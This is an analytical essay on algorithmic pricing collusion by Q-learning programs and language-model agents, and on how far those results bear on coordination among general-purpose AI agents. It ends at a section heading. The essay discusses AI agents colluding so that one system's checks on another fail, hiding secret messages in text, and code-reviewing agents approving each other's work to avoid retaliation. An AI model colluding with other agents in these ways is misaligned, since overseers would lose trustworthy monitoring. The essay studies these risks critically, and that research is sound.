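# What pricing collusion can and cannot tell us about coordination among general-purpose AI agents

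## The pricing experiments and what they are taken to show

Algorithmic collusion occurs when the programs that set prices for competing firms end up charging more than they would under competition, although nobody designed them to do so. Most of the evidence comes from simulations. Economists put two or more pricing programs into an artificial market, let them run for many rounds, and compare the resulting prices with those theory predicts under competition. In many of these simulations, prices settle well above the competitive level, even though the programs exchange no messages and are instructed only to earn money.

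Economists use the term tacit collusion when rivals keep prices high, or otherwise restrain competition, without any agreement or message between them. It worries competition authorities because the law mostly targets agreements. *Algorithmic collusion* (Dorner, 2021), a review of the early literature, quotes Stephen Breyer's explanation in a 1988 American ruling that no court can sensibly order a firm to set its prices without regard to how its competitors will react. This gap in the law mattered little while tacit collusion seemed hard to achieve, but pricing software may make it easier and is already common. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), the best-known simulation study, cites a survey of more than 1,600 best-selling Amazon items in which over a third of the vendors had automated their pricing by 2015.

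Companies now deploy LLM agents, programs in which a large language model chooses the actions, guided by written instructions. A general-purpose agent is an LLM agent that can use tools, write messages and run code on varied tasks, not only set a price. People who work on AI safety use the same pricing results to reason about these agents. They suggest that if simple pricing programs come to coordinate without being asked to, more capable agents may do so too, in settings that have nothing to do with prices. How far that follows depends on what the pricing experiments contain.

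### Why a high price can hold

In a simple example, two firms sell similar goods and set their prices at the same time each week. At the competitive price, or Nash price, neither firm can earn more that week by changing only its own price. The monopoly price is the one a single owner of both firms would choose to maximise their joint profit. Both firms earn more at the monopoly price than at the competitive price, but each would earn even more by undercutting the other while the other kept its price unchanged. Breaking the coordinated pattern for private gain in this way is called a deviation.

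Suppose two firms each earn a profit of C = 10 in a period when both charge the monopoly price, and N = 6 when both charge the competitive price. A firm that undercuts while its rival still charges the monopoly price earns D = 14. If the firms meet only once, the monopoly price cannot hold, because each firm would rather earn 14 than 10. Both cut their prices and end up with 6.

In a repeated game, the same firms play this round many times, with no known last round, and see what happened before they choose their next prices. A firm can then base its price on what its rival did, so a firm that cheats can later lose what it gained. How much that later loss matters depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight an agent puts on the next period's payoff relative to this one's. At δ = 0.9, a profit of 10 next period is worth 9 now, and the same profit two periods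 from now is worth 8.1.

The textbook strategy for holding a high price is grim trigger: charge the monopoly price until somebody undercuts, then charge the competitive price for ever. Against a rival that follows it, a firm that keeps to the high price earns C in every period, a stream worth C/(1 − δ) today. A firm that cheats earns D once and N ever after, worth D + δN/(1 − δ). Keeping to the high price pays at least as well when

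δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N).

The numerator is the one-time gain from cheating. The denominator is that gain plus C − N, the loss in each later period. With the payoffs above, the threshold is (14 − 10)/(14 − 6) = 0.5. At δ = 0.5, colluding and cheating are both worth 20. At δ = 0.9, colluding is worth 100 and cheating 68, and at δ = 0.2, colluding is worth 12.5 and cheating 15.5.

Milder punishments deter less. If the rival returns to the monopoly price after a single period at the competitive price, the cheat gains 4 now and loses 4 next period. Because later profits are discounted, cheating is always profitable. Two periods of punishment deter cheating only if δ is at least about 0.62. The threshold of 0.5 applies to the harshest punishment, in which the rival never returns to the monopoly price.

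Collusion can hold when this condition is met, but it need not happen. At δ = 0.9, charging the competitive price forever is also an equilibrium, as is settling on many of the prices in between. To collude, both firms must arrive at the same high price, and the same understanding of what follows a price cut, without communicating. Economists had long doubted that independent sellers could do this often, and the simulations tested whether learning programs could.

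### Two Q-learning programs in one market

Calvano and colleagues built a market with two firms, each with a production cost of 1 per unit. Customers buy one of the two products or neither, according to logit demand, a standard formula in which a lower price wins more customers but never all of them. A product with price p has an attractiveness of exp(4 × (2 − p)), and a firm's sales are its attractiveness divided by the sum of both firms' attractiveness plus 1, where the 1 represents buying nothing. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026), a later study that reuses the market, gives a competitive price of 1.473 and a monopoly price of 1.925. Under the demand formula, each firm earns about 0.223 per period at the competitive price and 0.337 at the monopoly price.

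Each firm could choose among 15 evenly spaced prices, from a little below the competitive price to a little above the monopoly price. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues set the discount factor at 0.95 and gave each program a memory of one period, so its choice could depend only on the two prices from the previous round.

Both firms used Q-learning, a trial-and-error algorithm that keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each action in each situation. Here a situation is a pair of last-round prices, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 of them, with 15 possible prices in each, or 3,375 cells. After every round the program revises one cell, the one for the situation it was in and the price it chose:

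new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the situation that follows).

The learning rate α sets how fast new experience replaces old. The second term in the bracket lets a program with a one-round memory learn to avoid price cuts. If cutting leads to a situation in which profits have been poor, the program's estimate for cutting falls.

A program that always picked the price with the highest estimate would never learn about the others, so in round t it picks a price at random with probability e^(−βt), which starts at 1 and shrinks. At the setting that Calvano and colleagues study most closely (α = 0.15, β = 0.000004), about two choices in three are still random after 100,000 rounds, and about one in fifty after a million. Neither program starts with any knowledge of demand, and the rival appears only as a price in the list of situations.

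No theorem guarantees that two such programs, each adapting to the other, will ever settle. The researchers therefore declared a session finished when neither program's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 rounds in a row, and they stopped any session that reached one billion rounds. Nearly all sessions finished before that limit. With mid-range values of α and β, this took 850,000 rounds on average, or about eight years at one price change every five minutes.

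To score the outcome they used a profit index, which shows where profits lie between the competitive level (0) and the monopoly level (1):

profit index = (π − πN) / (πM − πN),

where π is the average profit per firm once prices have settled, πN the competitive profit and πM the monopoly profit. Over a grid of 10,000 combinations of α and β, with 1,000 sessions for each, the index ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. In the setting they examined in detail it averaged 0.85, or about 0.32 per firm per round on the scale above. The sessions did not all look alike. In 28% of them both firms ended on one identical, constant price. In 37% the prices were constant but unequal, and in the rest they moved in cycles, mostly of two rounds.

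High prices might come from programs that had learned badly. To check this, Calvano and colleagues calculated each program's best response to its rival's final strategy in every finished session. In about half the sessions, both programs were playing their best responses along the path that prices took. Across all sessions, programs fell short of their best-response profit by an average of 0.2%.

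Calvano and colleagues also removed the conditions that theory requires for collusion. By the market's demand formula, each firm earns about 0.337 at the monopoly price and 0.223 under competition, while a firm that best undercuts a rival at the monopoly price earns about 0.412. The grim-trigger threshold for δ is therefore (0.412 − 0.337)/(0.412 − 0.223), or roughly 0.4, as they report. The value δ = 0.95 is far above this threshold. When they lowered δ to 0.35, the index fell to 0.16, barely more than the 0.12 that rounding to the 15-price grid could produce alone. The index rose slightly at still lower values, contrary to the theory, and they attributed this to a side effect of δ on the speed of learning. Programs with no memory, which cannot react to a price cut, also stayed near the competitive level.

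The paper is best known for its forced-deviation test, which copies a running market, makes one agent deviate in the copy, and compares how its rival behaves in the two. Once prices had settled, the researchers made one firm cut its price for a single round, to the level that would earn it the most in that round, and then let both programs carry on with what they had learned. In the next round the rival cut its price, and so did the firm that had deviated. From a settled price of 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54 whatever the size of the first firm's cut. Over the following five to seven rounds, both prices climbed back to roughly where they had started. The deviation was unprofitable overall in more than 95% of cases, and it typically reduced the deviating firm's discounted profit by 3 to 4%.

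Calvano and colleagues read this as enforcement, a response by the others that makes a deviation unprofitable, though other researchers dispute that the programs learned this. Grim trigger, which punishes a deviation forever, never appeared. Calvano and colleagues' explanation is that programs that experiment constantly would soon set off this endless punishment, so only forgiving strategies could survive the learning.

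The effect weakened but did not vanish in more complicated markets. The index was 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four. Calvano and colleagues compare this with laboratory studies of human sellers. The older studies often found tacit collusion with two sellers, rarely with three and almost never with four or more. The effect weakened most when a firm entered and left the market at random, which lowered the index below 0.60 and made deviation profitable in a sizeable share of cases.

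In another check, which bears more directly on agents in general, programs that had finished learning were paired with new partners trained elsewhere. The index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. It recovered to a somewhat lower level than before in less than a tenth of the original learning time, but each program had at first learned to coordinate with one particular opponent.

Calvano and colleagues called their work a proof of concept. They varied one complication at a time, used only programs of the same family, and left open whether collusion could arise on a commercially relevant time scale. A firm would have strong reason not to buy software that set erratic prices for eight years.

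### Language models in the same market

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, avoided the need for long training in the market by using a language model, which comes already trained. They kept the earlier experiment's logit demand and cost, and had GPT-4 set each firm's price for 300 rounds.

Each round, the model received a prompt containing an instruction to maximise the user's long-run profit, the production cost, a rough ceiling for sensible prices, and a record of the last 100 rounds showing all prices and the firm's own sales and profit. Because a language model keeps no memory between calls, the agent also wrote notes on its plans and insights, which were included in its next prompt. The instructions did not mention collusion, retaliation or price wars. The prompt did not describe the demand function or hint that the competitor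 was a computer, let alone a copy of the same model. The two agents could communicate only through the prices they set.

Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two slightly different instructions and averaged the last 50 rounds. Prices and profits were above the competitive level under both instructions, and under one of them profits were close to the monopoly maximum. The August 2026 revision of the paper reports the same pattern with GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, and with random demand, unequal products and differently instructed agents. So the need for 850,000 rounds was specific to Q-learning, and 300 rounds were enough for a model already trained on text about pricing.

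The size of the effect depends on the model. When Garra repeated the experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price under one instruction and only 29% under the other. Fish and colleagues note that their market is simple and that they tested a single time horizon. Their result shows that off-the-shelf models can quickly reach high prices in a small, stable market. It does not show how often they would do so in markets generally, and it does not cover tasks in which no one sets a price.

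### From pricing programs to agents in general

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) state the wider inference most fully in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research funder. They sort the failures of groups of AI systems into three kinds: agents with the same goal fail to work together, agents with different goals come into conflict, or agents cooperate where people do not want them to. They call the third kind collusion, and markets are their leading example. They argue, roughly, that AI systems can collude even if their developers did not intend it, since the systems may learn that colluding is profitable. They cite simulations and some market data, including a study of German petrol stations, which suggest that fairly crude pricing programs already do this. They expect the risk to grow because firms have strong financial reasons to deploy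 more advanced and more adaptive systems.

The argument then moves beyond markets. Many proposals for keeping AI safe use one system to check another, and these checks fail if the two cooperate. Hammond and colleagues worry that systems which learn to collude unnoticed would undermine these schemes. In their introduction they also cite Calvano and colleagues, alongside work on quite different subjects, to support the claim that groups of agents could develop dangerous capabilities or goals that no single member has. An experiment with two tables of 3,375 numbers is weak support for so broad a claim. They do acknowledge that the vast majority of research on AI collusion is either speculative or confined to simple settings, and they ask for tests in more complex ones.

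Hammond and colleagues also define collusion more broadly than economists do. Economists reserve the term for mixed-motive situations, in which each party could gain by cheating the others. Hammond and colleagues include common-interest situations, in which two agents want the same undesirable thing and neither gains by cheating. In the payoffs above, D is then no greater than C, so the threshold is zero or below and there is nothing to enforce. Agents could certainly coordinate in this way, but the pricing experiments are not evidence for it, because what is interesting in them is how cooperation survives the temptation to cheat.

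Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, treat the inference as settled enough to build on. They write of growing evidence that AI agents "can and do learn collusive strategies", and they describe two broad forms in the current literature, algorithmic collusion in markets (their example is Calvano and colleagues) and the hiding of secret messages in ordinary text. They then propose a version for systems of AI agents of each tool that people use against cartels, such as fines, rewards for informers, audits, market design and governance rules. For instance, an agent that joined in a forbidden pattern might lose access to tools or shared memory, and the first agent to report one might escape penalty.

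The same paper lists the conditions that make collusion easy for people: a small group of actors who meet repeatedly and can observe each other, high stakes, barriers to entry, the ability to detect and punish cheating, and weak regulatory oversight. The simulated pricing market fits these conditions closely, but a typical collection of software agents fits them much less well. A remedy that makes punishment harder or partners less predictable does little where coordination did not depend on punishment or predictability.

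A third paper, *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), makes the strongest claim about the models themselves. It reports that agents running on DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, tacitly colluded in the same kind of pricing game even when the prompt told them not to. It concludes that such agents are predisposed to collude and should need a certificate before they make market decisions. It also responds to the objection that small closed markets induce collusion, which would not carry over to markets where new competitors can enter or where agents cannot fully see each other's moves. It replies that this objection would count against any simulation, and that real markets would make coordination easier because they add stable sets of competitors, repeated dealings and persistent demand.

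That second answer is reasonable for markets in petrol or air fares, but it doesn't help with general-purpose agents, which may lack a stable set of competitors and repeated dealings. The first answer is too broad, because researchers can test an objection to one specific feature of a simulation by changing that feature, as Calvano and colleagues did when they paired the algorithms with new partners.

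Five years earlier, Dorner had been much more skeptical. Dorner argued that simulated markets were simple enough for simple algorithms, and so avoided most of the problems that machine learning faces in practice. More advanced systems learned slowly. Agent57, a DeepMind program that plays Atari games, needed the equivalent of more than 40 years of play. Firms could not let a program experiment that long with real customers, and training it in a simulator would not help much, because small differences in the strategies that agents met during training could badly damage their ability to coordinate later. Machine learning's best-known successes had mostly come in games such as Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss and the players have no reason to coordinate. Dorner thought collusion by self-learning agents in real markets was very unlikely within the next few years, and that it was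 too early to rewrite antitrust law for them. To Dorner, the more immediate problem seemed to be competitors using one shared algorithm to set their prices.

The review's point about speed now looks weaker. Within three years, language models were reaching high prices in a few hundred rounds because they had learned from text before entering the market, a possibility the review did not consider. Its point about partners has held up better, and the re-pairing test supports it, at least for Q-learning. Its criticism of simple markets still applies to Fish and colleagues, who reused the simple market to make their results comparable.

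### What the pricing game builds in

Both experiments give the agents conditions that favour coordination, or at least make it possible to recognise. These conditions are easy to overlook because they hold in every round of every run.

| Condition | Calvano and colleagues | Fish and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A profit signal | Exact profit after every round | Exact profit after every round, with an instruction to maximise it in the long run |
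| A narrow range of actions | One of 15 prices | One number, with a rough ceiling |
| Visible moves in a steady market | Both prices of the last round; fixed demand | All prices of the last 100 rounds; fixed demand |
| Similar rivals | The same algorithm with the same settings | The same model, in the main runs with the same instructions |
| A permanent opponent | The same rival until prices settle; discount factor 0.95 | The same rival for 300 rounds |
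| No communication | Prices only | Prices only |

Silence, in the last row, is the only condition that makes coordination harder, so agents that can write to each other might coordinate more than the pricing programs did. The other five conditions all make coordination easier, and a general-purpose agent may have none of them. For example, a company might use an agent to organise a conference. The agent's objective is a paragraph of prose with no profit figure. It can send any message and call any tool it has access to, so it and another agent have no shared list of actions from which both could pick the same one. It deals with a hotel's agent for an afternoon and perhaps never again. It sees the hotel's offers but not what the hotel tells other customers, and the hotel's agent may run on another company's model.

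For agents with open-ended actions, changing partners and vague objectives, each condition therefore needs checking separately, against the threshold as well as intuition. When agents interact only briefly, future payoffs matter less, which lowers δ. A vague objective makes the payoffs D, C and N unclear. If one agent cannot see what another did, the formula may hold without supporting coordination, because agents cannot punish a deviation they have not noticed.

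## Whether the high prices were enforced

Two explanations fit the high prices that Calvano and colleagues recorded. The programs may have learned that a price cut brings retaliation, and kept prices high to avoid it. Or they may have learned badly, and never discovered that a lower price would earn more. Customers pay the same in both cases, but the two explanations lead to different expectations about other agents. Retaliation depends on the structure of the game, so the high price should fall if the rivals stop meeting or cannot see a cut, whatever software they use. If the cause is a learning error, which depends on the software, the high price can persist even between agents that cannot see each other, and can vanish when somebody changes how one of them experiments.

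Economists usually count high prices as collusion only if a scheme of rewards and punishments sustains them. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) quotes Calvano and colleagues' version of this rule, which excludes high prices that result from a "failure to optimize." Since 2020, however, researchers have found several ways for learning programs to reach high prices without such a scheme.

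### High prices without threats

A program that tries low prices too rarely, or stops trying them too soon, can settle on a high price because it misjudges what a low price would earn. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Abada and Lambin simulated a few simple learning programs that operated batteries, buying and selling a storable good. The programs learned only from past market prices and their own payoffs, yet they quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin concluded that the cause could be imperfect exploration rather than sophistication, and that a regulator could correct it by stepping in while the programs were still learning. If they are right, better learners should be less prone to this kind of high price, whereas the usual worry is that more capable agents will collude more.

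Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, worked out a subtler route to collusion. In their game, each of two players has $2 and chooses whether to invest it in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. At g = 1.8, each gets $3.60 if both invest and $2 if neither does. If only one invests, that player gets $1.80 and the other gets $3.80. Keeping the money pays more whatever the other player does. Two Q-learning programs play this game repeatedly, with no memory of earlier rounds. Each program estimates the value of investing and the value of keeping the money, and picks the choice with the higher estimate, except in a fraction ε of rounds when it chooses at random.

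When both programs invest for a while, each builds up a high estimate for investing. Now and then one of them keeps its money at random, earns $3.80, and raises its estimate for keeping. Eventually that estimate overtakes the other, and the program switches. Its partner soon switches too, because keeping now earns it more. Both then earn $2, and their estimates for keeping fall. Their estimates for investing stay close to what they were when both invested, because they now invest only in occasional random rounds. Once the estimate for keeping drops below the estimate for investing, both programs go back to investing. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. Neither program has any record of what the other did, although the low earnings after one switches to keeping look like punishment to an observer.

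They also derived how much experimentation prevents it. If ε is at least

1 − √((2 − g)/g),

the programs always end up keeping their money. At g = 1.8 the threshold is about 0.67, so even very frequent experiments may not be enough, while at g = 1.2 it is about 0.18. Below the threshold, the outcome depends on the initial estimates, and programs that fall into the cooperative pattern invest at least half the time. The proof covers a smoothed version of the game in which both programs start with the same estimates, but ordinary simulations showed similar cycles. The effect comes from one detail of the algorithm, which is that estimates for rarely chosen actions go out of date. When a program updates all its estimates at the same speed, it disappears.

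Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, studied simpler programs still. A bandit algorithm, in their sense, keeps the average reward of each of its actions and knows nothing else, including whether it has a rival. Suppose two such programs each earn 0.8 when both price high and 0.4 when both price low, and that a lone undercutter earns 1 and its victim 0. A program will rate the high price above the low one whenever

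0.8 × H + 0.6 × L > 1,

where H is the share of its high-price rounds in which the rival also priced high, and L is the same share for low prices. If the two programs choose independently and each price is equally likely, both shares are one half, the left side is 0.7, and the low price looks better, as it should. If the programs always move together, both shares are 1, the left side is 1.4, and the high price looks better. Neither program has ever seen what undercutting earns.

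The outcome therefore depends on how much randomness each program contains. Two identical programs with no randomness always choose the same price as each other and end at the high price. Programs that keep exploring at random at a constant rate never end there in the long run. Programs that explore at first and then commit may or may not end there. If they commit after a single random round, the chance of ending at the high price is one in four whatever the payoffs, and it shrinks exponentially the longer they explore.

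In all these cases, a program fails to find out what undercutting would earn. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that high prices do not require this failure either. In their model, two sellers choose prices on a fine grid between 0 and 1, the cheaper one serves the whole market, and ordinary competition would push the price close to 0. One seller uses a no-regret algorithm, which over a long run earns nearly as much as the best fixed price would have against the same rival. The other may use any policy that earns at least as much as pricing at random. Under these assumptions, both sellers earn a constant share of the monopoly profit, no matter how fine the grid is.

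For example, suppose the second seller picks a random price between 0 and 1 each round, with all prices equally likely, and never reacts to the first seller. If the first seller charges p, it is cheaper with probability 1 − p, so it earns p(1 − p) on average, which is largest at p = 0.5. The first seller therefore learns to charge about 0.5 and earns about 0.25 per round. The second seller makes a sale whenever its price falls below 0.5, and earns about 0.125 on average. Buyers pay about 0.375 on average. A better-chosen fixed mix of prices raises that average to about 0.74 in the researchers' numerical calculations. If the first seller's no-regret algorithm also meets a somewhat stricter condition, neither seller can gain more than a negligible amount per round by switching to any other algorithm, so the high prices are an equilibrium.

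This result requires an adaptive seller facing one that behaves differently, because prices fell to the competitive level when both sellers used common no-regret algorithms of one broad family. The adaptive seller would cut its price if its rival settled on low prices, which might be considered a threat, but it would do so because the cut was profitable at the time, not to deter anyone.

Firms can also change their software's settings, and if one firm gains by doing so, collusion that arose by accident during learning may not last. Conjeaud (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, let two firms choose how much their memoryless Q-learning programs explore. In every equilibrium, both earned more than they would under competition. In simulations, though, each firm had a reason to explore more than was good for the pair, because its program then undercut more often while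 the other was still cooperating, so competition over the settings weakened collusion without eliminating it. Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, let firms choose the learning rate, the exploration rate and the discount factor, and simulated a million combinations. They found a single equilibrium, with prices only slightly above the competitive level. Strongly collusive prices required the two firms to tune their programs jointly, which the researchers consider explicit collusion by the designers. The results may differ partly because Conjeaud's firms aimed to maximize average profit in the very long run, while those of Carissimo and colleagues aimed to maximize the average over 40,000 rounds, including any profit lost during learning.

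Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel found in *Artificial Collusion* (2026) that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria, but only on timescales that are irrelevant to the firm's objective.

None of this proves that the programs of 2020 were merely confused. Spontaneous coupling needs no memory, yet in Calvano and colleagues' market the programs without memory stayed near the competitive price, so coupling alone did not produce the high prices there. The programs with memory also came close to playing their best responses. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, cite a 2023 article by Calvano and colleagues, *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?*, as part of a continuing debate over what can be inferred from a rival's response to a deviation. The response is hard to interpret partly because a rival's price cut usually lowers a firm's own most profitable price for that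 period. Tran and Yu calculate that in the logit pricing game, a firm maximizing only its current profit lowers its price by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit its rival cuts. A price that falls after a forced deviation may therefore reflect either enforcement or ordinary competition.

### A stricter test

Tran and Yu built an audit that takes this into account and applied it to Q-learning programs, to language models trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), and to language models given only written instructions. The agents played the pricing game and a trading game, in which traders who know an asset's value decide how much of it to order. Larger orders move the price against every trader, so a cartel would order less.

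For the audit's main test, the forced-deviation test, Tran and Yu copied the market along with the agents' histories and notes, then made one firm cut its price in the copy. They measured how much lower the rival's price was in the copy than in the original, per unit of the cut. For example, if both firms charge 1.81 and the deviator cuts to 1.63 in the copy, a rival that drops to 1.63 there but stays at 1.81 in the original has a response of 1. Language models choose their words partly at random, so Tran and Yu gave both versions the same random draws to keep them from diverging by chance. When they ran the test without a deviation, the rival's actions agreed in 94 to 98% of calls for models they hosted themselves. Agreement was only 23 to 45% for models reached through OpenAI's service, which adds noise to those results but no bias. Tran and Yu call the response punishment only if it exceeds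 that of a firm maximising its current profit and the deviation is unprofitable.

They also ran placebos, which were agents that could not be colluding. Some traded alone, some were told to care only about the current period, and some were trained without credit for later profits. If a placebo produces the same pattern, the pattern is not evidence of collusion.

Another check was to multiply every cost and price by ten, which is like switching to a different currency. Any equilibrium, collusive or competitive, keeps its place on the scale from competitive to monopoly prices after this change. An agent whose place on that scale moves is following a fixed rule about numbers.

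Finally, Tran and Yu checked that the audit would catch agents known to punish. They told pricing agents running on Qwen3-8B, an openly available model, to hold the monopoly price and answer a cut with one period at the competitive price. The rival lowered its price by 1.72 for each unit of the cut, and the deviation lost money. Q-learning programs trained in Calvano and colleagues' manner lowered their price by 1.3 times the rival's cut, and the deviation again lost money. This response is well above what current profit alone would justify, so it supports the original reading of the 2020 result in the pricing game. In the trading game, Q-learning programs also held back, but no rival reacted to a deviation and deviating was profitable, so their restraint was not enforced.

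Of nine language models that set prices on written instructions alone, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a 10% cut almost exactly, with a response of 1.01, compared with 0.37 for a firm maximising current profit. Even so, it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. The other models mostly followed rules tied to the numbers they were given. Changing the currency unit moved the price index in six of seven setups that Tran and Yu ran with their own prompt.

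Fish and colleagues had earlier inferred retaliation partly because a firm's price tended to follow its rival's previous price. In a placebo test, Tran and Yu found the same correlation with gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, after telling it to ignore future profits. The correlation alone therefore can't show that firms were punishing their rivals.

### What training taught small models

Tran and Yu also trained small language models, mainly Qwen3-0.6B, to set prices against different opponents. The training method, GRPO, runs groups of parallel sessions and makes an answer more likely if it earned more than the group's average. Before training, the model charged far more than a monopolist would, earned 13% of the competitive profit and did not respond to its rival.

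In self-play, where the agent trains against copies of itself, it ended near the competitive price. It added 0.50 to its cost in practically every round, and the competitive markup is 0.47. When Tran and Yu multiplied prices by ten, the competitive markup rose to 4.73, but the agent kept its habit of adding 0.50. Its copies never systematically cheated on it, so nothing in training linked its price to the rival's.

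Next, the agent trained against a tit-for-tat rival, a script that opened at the monopoly price and then copied the agent's previous price. Undercutting this rival wins customers for one period, but the rival matches the cut in the next. Agents that received credit for later profits learned to stay at the monopoly price, while agents without that credit undercut until prices were competitive.

The agents next faced a rival that charged the monopoly price but cut it by 10 to 25% in about half of all periods. An agent could stop the cuts for ten periods by starting a price war, which meant charging at least 0.1 less than both the competitive price and the rival's reduced price. A war cost about 27% of one period's competitive profit, but over a 16-period session it earned 5% more than the best alternative because it prevented later cuts. In nine separate training runs, no agent learned to start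 a price war. The agents learned to copy the rival's last price, which raised profit immediately because the rival returned to the monopoly price whether or not the agent had responded.

Tran and Yu then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. The table shows results from the first training run for each opponent, except in the last column, which counts all runs.

| Trained against | Price index (0 competitive, 1 monopoly) | Rival's response to a 10% cut, per unit | Result for the firm that cut | Runs in which the pair enforced high prices |
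|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 0.06 | 0.00 | Small loss | None; prices were not high |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.17 | 0.00 | Gain of 0.39 of a period's competitive profit | 0 of 3 |
| A cheater | 1.16 | 1.00 | Loss of 0.18 | 4 of 9 |

Both agents in the last two rows charge twice their cost in almost every period and earn about 1.5 times the competitive profit, but they respond differently to a price cut. The agent trained against tit-for-tat has learned that price cuts are punished, but its copy would never punish one, so a firm that undercut it would profit. The agent trained against a cheater follows any change in the rival's price. When two such agents meet, they play tit-for-tat, so undercutting loses money.

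No one had trained that agent to sustain a cartel, and the enforcement is a fragile by-product of copying. Cuts of up to 5% are profitable even when the rival matches them, because the pair charges more than the monopoly price and a small cut brings both firms closer to it. Cuts of 20% are unprofitable. In two of the nine runs, the copies started a price war by undercutting each other, and two of the four runs that counted as enforced did so only narrowly. With so few runs, the true share of enforced runs could be anywhere from 14 to 79%.

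The agents hardly ever tried a price war, so they did not learn to use one. In each of the nine runs, they responded to cheating about 40,000 times, and only 5 to 23 of those responses were price wars. Early in a session, a war would have earned more than matching the cheater's price, by about one period's competitive profit, so the training method would have rewarded it. Four larger, untrained Qwen3 models, the biggest with 32 billion parameters, started a war only twice in 31,543 responses. Q-learning programs, which try every price, learned the price war in 49 of 50 runs when they had 30 times as much experience as the language models, but in only one of 50 with the same amount.

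Tran and Yu checked this by replacing one in ten of the model's answers with a price war and training the model as if it had chosen that answer. The model learned to wage price wars in all four runs. In three of them, the agents did so only in situations like those in training, and not at the price two copies of the model settled on, so only one of the four pairs enforced its high price.

Poor exploration can therefore either support high prices or undermine them. In Abada and Lambin's market, it could produce high prices because the programs did not discover that competing was profitable. Here, it kept agents from discovering the punishment that would have protected high prices. The effect depends on what a model tends to try before training, which can differ greatly between a table of random prices and a model trained on human text.

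Tran and Yu state most of the limits of these experiments. The trained models had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and training lasted at most a few hundred steps, with two players in two stylised markets. The test forces a deviation for one period only, so it could miss an agent that punishes only persistent cheating. It also requires a market that can be copied. Tran and Yu did not test tool-using agents or the leading models of companies other than OpenAI. The only prompted pricing agent that punished was the strongest one they tested, so the small models' failure is weak evidence about later and larger ones. They warn against reading their results as proof that language models cannot collude.

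### Reading what the agents write

A language model's explanations of its decisions may not show whether it would retaliate, so a regulator may still need to run copies of a market. In Tran and Yu's pricing game, GPT-5.2 wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses, and it did retaliate. Openly available models mentioned them in up to 16% of responses but never retaliated.

Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, compared the stated reasoning of nine language models with their conduct as they set prices for 300 rounds in markets with two or three firms. To compare causal claims, they extracted from each model's written reasoning its claims about which quantities affected which others, for example that the rival's price affected its own sales, and checked these against the statistical dependencies in the actual prices and profits. To compare intent, they measured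 how often the reasoning sounded competitive or cooperative against how often the prices were.

Across the nine models, accuracy about causes had no significant relation to collusion in the two-firm market. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most collusive model, with a profit index of 0.98 in that market. Its stated intentions were cooperative and closely matched its prices, but its account of what influenced what was among the least accurate. GPT-5 gave the most accurate account and still earned well above the competitive level, with an index of 0.56 for two firms and 0.27 for three.

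A regulator reading Sonnet's reasoning could have noticed the cooperation, as Lee and Park acknowledge. But checking whether a model's explanations are accurate would not have reliably singled out either model, because a model can charge high prices and explain them accurately. Nine models are too few to rule out a moderate relation, and the measure of intent is crude because it relies on keywords and counts any price above the rival's last one as cooperative. Lee and Park measured collusion by profits alone and did not force any deviations, so their study can't show whether Sonnet's high prices were enforced or whether, like the tit-for-tat-trained agent, it would have let a cheater profit.

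### What an outcome measure can prove

A profit index, or any other score of a group of agents' performance, can show that a result is far from a chosen benchmark, which may be enough to estimate how much customers overpaid. Whether the high prices were enforced depends on how the agents would have responded if one of them had cut its price, and a record of their usual behaviour may not show this. If both firms charge the same price in every period, there is no variation from which to infer a reaction.

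Traders can earn high profits without coordinating, and can earn low profits even when they are able to enforce an agreement. In Tran and Yu's trading game, a model trained in self-play learned to order an amount equal to the asset's value, which was given in its prompt. In a market with much random trading by others, this habit earned 1.15 times the competitive profit, about as much as a cartel's 1.125. In a market with less random trading, the same habit looked far more competitive than the competitive benchmark. The agent placed the same orders when it was the only trader, so it can't have been coordinating with anyone. Traders running on GPT-5.4-nano, by contrast, punished deviation when told to and made it unprofitable, but they earned less than they would have under ordinary competition.

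For general-purpose agents the problem starts earlier, because there is often no benchmark. Suppose two agents review each other's code and approve almost everything. The code may be good, both may share a lenient habit, or each may have learned that a rejection brings rejections in return. The approval rate is the same in all three cases, and nobody can calculate what it would be under competition. A developer could copy the session, force one agent to reject a change, and see whether the other treats it more harshly than in the original. If so, hiding the reviewers' identities from each other should help, because neither could tell whom to retaliate against. If not, anonymity would not change the approval rate, and the developer would have to check the code and change the reviewers.

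## Measured profit and open-ended goals

Nobody can calculate a competitive approval rate for the two code reviewers, because nobody has quantified what either gains from a review. Pricing agents receive their profit as a number in every round. The language models that Fish and colleagues tested read it in their prompts, and a Q-learning program needs it to update its estimates.

### What the profit figure does

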